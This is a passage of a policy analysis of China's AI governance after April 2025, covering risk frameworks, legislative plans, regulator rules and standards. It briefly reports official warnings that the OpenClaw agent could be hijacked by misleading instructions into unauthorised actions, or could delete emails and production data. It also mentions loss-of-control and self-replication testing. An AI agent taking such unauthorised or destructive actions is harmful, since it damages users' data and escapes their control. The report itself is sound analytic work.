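In July 2025 two Chinese institutions, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its "yellow lines" are early-warning indicators, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protections and oversight before going further. Its "red lines" mark unacceptable risks, and crossing one can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework names question sets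 for testing it. It also sets thresholds for cyberattacks and loss of control. Although voluntary, the framework comes closer than anything in the TC260 guide to an early-warning system for the models themselves.

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported that it had tested fifteen code-writing models from the Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen families and rated two as high risk. It was concerned, among other things, about how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. Only three of thirteen Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey had published any risk evaluations.

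Other safety promises have also gone unkept. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Eight of the twenty signatories worldwide had not published one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause development from its own policy. Zhang and colleagues use this record to argue for legal requirements. The argument is a good one, but a poor test is still uninformative when the law requires it. They concede that their remedy works only for dangers that somebody has anticipated and can measure, and that it does little for the response and recovery phases.

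### What came before the speech and what followed

Xi's remarks can't have prompted the listing of AI in the emergency plan or TC260's draft guide, because both came first. Nor can they have prompted the safety standard with the 31 risks, which also calls for providers to plan for emergencies. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) gives its issue date as 25 April 2025, the day he spoke. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and others had already asked governments for institutions for AI "emergency preparedness" in their September 2024 statement calling AI safety a global public good.

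Xi's speechwriters may instead have picked up a phrase already circulating in the bureaucracy. His endorsement could still have sped things up. TC260 finished its guide less than five months after the speech, and in October 2025 legislators added AI risk monitoring to the Cybersecurity Law. But TC260 had already finished taking comments on its draft and would probably have published a final version anyway.

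Early warning had a practical test in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that misleading instructions, bad settings or hijackers could cause the agent to take unauthorised actions. In March China's computer emergency centre warned that it might misunderstand a user and delete emails or core production data. Regulators also restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, citing data security.

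China has people who watch for AI problems and report them, but they work for bodies set up to deal with software flaws and cyberattacks. The restrictions came only after the program was in wide use. That timing is reasonable for an agent that might wipe an inbox, but it would be too late for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

In August 2026, the industry ministry and other Chinese bodies submitted a revised draft on managing generative AI incidents to the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU (*2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management*, 2026). The ministry's trial emergency plan for data-security incidents could serve as a model for a fuller domestic system for AI. It sets four levels of severity and puts a named leading group in charge, which the national plan does not do for AI.

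The most senior official to call for something new was Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, almost seventeen months after Xi had asked for monitoring and early warning. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wrote in a magazine published by the CAC that he wanted an AI security supervision platform to strengthen risk monitoring and provide early warnings, along with stronger security reviews and closer coordination among departments. He presumably knew about the vulnerability database and the computer emergency centre but thought they weren't enough.

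He would probably want the platform to watch for the dangers he listed, which include political rumours spread with generative AI, automated hacking, foreign spies who use AI to collect data, and Chinese users who feed sensitive information to foreign chatbots. He called the rumours a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". In China Daily's account, he did not mention weapons built with AI's help or systems that escape human control. The newspaper did not report which agency would run the platform or whether developers would have to send it their test results.

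## Laws, regulations, standards and ethical norms

China still had no comprehensive AI law in November 2026, although officials were promising one more firmly than before. After Xi's remarks, legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, the internet regulator introduced rules for chatbots that imitate people, and standards bodies continued to publish standards. Agencies had already scheduled much of the other regulatory work when he spoke.

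### What analysts expected in spring 2025

Scott Singer wrote in Webster and Loke's collection that Xi's directives "signal imminent regulatory action". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, in the same collection, were doubtful. They agreed that Xi might want to fast-track safety rules, but couldn't tell whether a speech would speed anything up, because the standards bodies already had detailed workplans. The newsletter of their organisation, Concordia AI, was a little more hopeful, saying that new standards or regulations might come faster.

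Nine months after the Third Plenum promised oversight systems for AI safety, ChinaTalk's contributor saw no "substantive fruit" apart from the China AI Safety and Development Association, and thought that was mostly a talk shop for dealing with foreigners.

New rules after April 2025 would not alone prove Singer right, because Chinese regulators had been issuing AI rules for years. A better test is whether a rule was already scheduled or drafted before Xi spoke.

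### The proposed AI law

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish an annual legislative plan. The State Council drafts many of the bills, and the Standing Committee decides when to review them, so a bill needs support from both.

| Year | Official plans for an AI law |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The State Council lists a draft AI law among the bills it is preparing to submit |
| 2024 | The State Council again plans to submit a draft |
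| 2025 | The legislature promises research in March and lists AI as a preparatory project; the State Council gives the law no higher priority in May |
| 2026 | The legislature promises research in March and keeps AI as a preparatory project; the State Council promises in May to speed up comprehensive legislation but names no AI bill |

China looked closest to passing an AI law in 2024. That April, the law firm Akin reported in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the State Council would submit a draft to the Standing Committee within the year. The public never saw a draft, and the Standing Committee did not review one.

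Officials were already backing away from a comprehensive AI law before the Politburo met in April 2025. In March, Zhao Leji, chairman of the National People's Congress Standing Committee, promised more research on AI, big data and the digital economy. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) interpreted this as caution about such a law while industry wanted growth and China was competing with the United States. The legislature's 2025 plan listed the law as a preliminary project, according to BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*.

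The State Council's 2025 plan came out on 14 May, less than three weeks after the study session. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) reports that the AI law "did not advance on the priority ladder". This is only weak evidence against Singer, since officials had probably settled most of the plan before Xi spoke.

March 2026 is a fairer test, because the bureaucracy had had almost a year to respond by then. Zhao (2026), in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, promised to "strengthen research on legislation in artificial intelligence and other sectors". He had promised nearly the same thing before the speech. He also named more than thirty laws that the legislature would pass or revise in 2026, including laws on childcare and Antarctica.

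The details of the two 2026 plans also make a quick law look unlikely. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills for further review, 19 for a first review and a looser set of preparatory projects. AI comes last among the preparatory projects, after online abuse. The Standing Committee asks the "relevant parties" to research and draft these, and will review the results if circumstances allow. It also refers to legislative projects on the "healthy development" of AI, which need not mean a single law.

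The State Council was more ambitious in the preface to its own plan, published on 11 May 2026, where it promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (translated in China IP Law Update, *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, 2026). But the plan lists 42 bills that the government will submit or is preparing, and none of them is an AI law. It also includes a catch-all category for projects that the central leadership assigns, so Xi could still have a bill added at any time.

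Officials' language became firmer during 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up research on AI legislation, as Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported. By the end of July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, spoke of speeding up the AI law itself. According to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026), he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

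On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said the government would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised narrower laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical guidelines for an AI system's whole life. Caixin reported the statement in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) and noted that China still had no unified national AI law. No official draft seems to have appeared since.

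The wording changed from "research" to "accelerate" a year or more after the speech. By then Xi had spoken about AI several more times and the technology had advanced considerably, so it is hard to attribute much of the change to the April 2025 remarks. The new promise is also weaker than the old one in one respect, because in 2024 the State Council planned to submit an actual bill.

A search for the text of "China's AI law" turns up several documents, all written by scholars. The best known is the AI Model Law, by a group under Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The group published its first version in August 2023 and its third on 29 March 2025, four weeks before the study session. The model law would require licences for high-risk uses of AI. Akin explains that under the second version, developers would need a licence only for activities on a "negative list" and would register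 the rest.

The third version of the Model Law also protects whistleblowers who report serious dangers or faked safety assessments. Concordia AI considers the Model Law influential as expert advice, but not an official draft. Scholars at Zhejiang University published their own proposal in October 2026. The government is free to use or ignore either proposal.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

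The most important change in national law after the speech was an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which legislators adopted in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to support basic research, key technologies such as algorithms, and AI infrastructure, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. Under the amendment, the state also encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity.

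All of these are tasks for the state. Article 20 doesn't require companies to run safety tests, for example. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* finds no detailed compliance duties in the article, but notes that it puts AI governance into a statute and gives regulators a basis for later rules. California's SB 53, which Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, by contrast requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death.

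The amendment was under way long before April 2025. The CAC published a first draft in 2022, mainly to raise penalties, and the AI article came later. The day before the bill's second reading on 24 October 2025, Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) reported that the draft "adds new provisions" on AI, so the AI article seems to have been added after the first reading in September.

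The wording also suggests a link with Xi. Wang Xiang, the legislature's spokesman, said one aim of the revision was for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and equitable manner", according to China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025). Xinhua's summary of the April session has almost the same phrase. Officials routinely repeat Xi's slogans, so this doesn't prove that the speech caused the article in the law, but no other lawmaking from the period has a stronger apparent link to the speech.

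It was a small result, though. When Zhao summarized the amendment for the full legislature five months later, he mentioned legal accountability, data security and personal information, but not AI.

### Rules from the internet regulator

When Xi called for AI laws and regulations in April 2025, China already had binding rules for chatbots and a regulator with almost two years of experience in the field. The CAC's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to register and pass a security assessment. For the assessment, providers have to show that their models uphold "core socialist values", do not discriminate, deal fairly in business, respect people's rights and are reasonably transparent and reliable.

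Several measures that took effect after the speech had been issued before it. IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law* covers the labelling rules, which require providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The CAC and three other agencies issued these rules in March 2025, and they began to apply in September.

On 30 April 2025, five days after the study session, the CAC announced a campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included unregistered services and apps for making fake nude pictures. In the first phase, the agency took action against more than 3,500 AI products and about 3,700 accounts, and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. The CAC had already put the campaign on its list for the year in February, so it is weak support for Singer's prediction. The totals are also a poor measure of safety, since a fake-nude app and an unregistered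 homework helper each count as one product.

The clearest example of a new rule is the CAC's measures on human-like AI. The draft, published on 27 December 2025, would cover services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public, such as AI companions and virtual idols. It called on providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. The measures took effect in July 2026.

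No draft had appeared before Xi spoke, so the measures count in favour of Singer's prediction, though a gap of eight months only loosely fits "imminent". Chambers, a legal publisher, describes the draft as a response to new business models, and that explanation seems sufficient. Companion apps were spreading quickly, and the CAC would have had reason to regulate them without a Politburo session. The measures fit Xi's request for "application norms", but nearly any rule about how people use AI would too.

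Xi had also asked for policies. In a white paper on national security published soon after the speech, the State Council promised "agile governance", different levels of control for different risks, and fast responses. Its main AI policy of 2025, the "AI Plus" plan released in August, mostly aims to get hospitals, factories, schools and government offices to use more AI.

### Standards and ethics

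Wagner and Zhou were most doubtful about standards, and the dates support their doubts. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which lists 31 risks, has the same date as the study session and developed from requirements that TC260 published in February 2024.

The standard turns the general duties in the 2023 measures into requirements a company can test. Its 31 risks fall under five headings: banned content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliable service. In the February 2024 version, a provider had to test its model on at least 300 questions from a bank of questions it should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. A model could not pass by refusing everything, because the provider also had to try ordinary questions on sensitive subjects such as politics and history, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of those.

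The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which companies can in principle ignore. But a company that wants to register a chatbot has good reason to follow it, because the security assessment has largely the same requirements. This makes the standard more powerful than TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers weapons and loss of control but doesn't determine whether a product can go on sale.

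By August 2026 China had nearly 200 key AI standards, a vice minister of industry said in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). These standards cover far more than safety. Two years earlier, the government had set targets for 2026 in a national guide to AI standards, which CSET translated. Xi's speech may have helped some of the standards get through the committees faster, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

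Work on AI ethics rules also began before the speech. A government expert committee issued ethics guidelines for AI in 2021, and general rules on ethics review for science and technology, which already covered some AI research, took effect in December 2023. In August 2025, after the speech, the industry ministry published draft measures on ethics specifically for AI, which extended a system that institutions were already using. A year later, the vice minister said the government was organizing several cities to try out AI ethics reviews and related services.

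In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments arranged by a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to test models before and after release. Zhang and colleagues report that five more companies signed and that a July 2025 update added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which they think may refer to catastrophic misuse. The update is one of the few cases where a text became more concerned with extreme risks soon after Xi's speech, but the commitments are voluntary.

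### Narrow rules first or a single law

China's slow progress on a comprehensive AI law is partly a choice. China first passes what officials call "small, fast and flexible" rules on particular problems, and will write a unified law when conditions are ripe. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended this approach in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). He argues that AI in a hospital and AI in a factory have little in common, and that a law for both could end up as a list of empty principles. Court cases and local experiments can meanwhile show what works. The state magazine Liaowang made a similar case for local laws in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), describing them as a way to explore options for national safety rules.

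In August 2026 the National People's Congress Standing Committee reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026) describes. Under the revision, a self-driving car would have to pass a test on obeying traffic rules before anyone could register it. If the car ran a red light, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the offence. Delivery platforms could not use algorithms to push their riders into breaking traffic laws. These duties are precise, and legislators could agree on them without first deciding what counts as AI or how to regulate a chatbot. The police ministry had proposed rules for self-driving cars as early as 2021, so this bill owes little to the study session.

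Narrow rules also suit the companies. Zhi wants lawmakers to prioritise removing obstacles to AI development, such as unclear rights over training data, and to leave room for trial and error. The slow pace makes sense for a leadership that listed opportunities before risks. A broad safety law written in 2024 might have imposed licences on Chinese developers just as they were catching up with American ones.

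The drawback is a "patchwork of agency-level rules", as Trivium China's *China to speed up efforts on AI regulation* (2026) calls it. For example, if a robotaxi had a voice assistant that befriended regular passengers, the police would deal with the car's driving, the CAC with the assistant's conversation, and the industry ministry might want an ethics review of the whole system. If the assistant distracted the car's safety operator and caused a crash, each agency could reasonably think that another should investigate.

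Agency rules also have less force than laws. Chinese ministries can set only modest fines on their own authority and need a statute for heavier ones. Zhi wants the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments eventually raised to a higher legal level, so that they have more authority and are easier to enforce. He also sees gaps in the rules on who is liable when a developer, a service provider and a user have all contributed to some harm.

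Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside him, thinks AI legislation should concentrate on an overall framework that settles who decides what and by which procedure. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which excerpts the interview in English, combines the two men's answers into one statement, which hides this difference in emphasis.

The case for a single law is strongest for the most dangerous systems. Rules for particular uses work well when a product has a clear use, but a general model that could help someone attack a power grid doesn't belong to any one industry. Registration may also miss it if the developer never offers it to the public. Either one article in a single law or a narrow rule on powerful models could close this gap. China had neither in November 2026, so the argument for "narrow rules first" justifies the existing rules better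 than it justifies this gap.

Zhi says lawmakers need to understand three things before they write a comprehensive law: how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how well the present rules work. The first is close to Xi's instruction to grasp the "trends and laws" of AI, so officials can quote him as easily to support delaying the law as to support passing it quickly.
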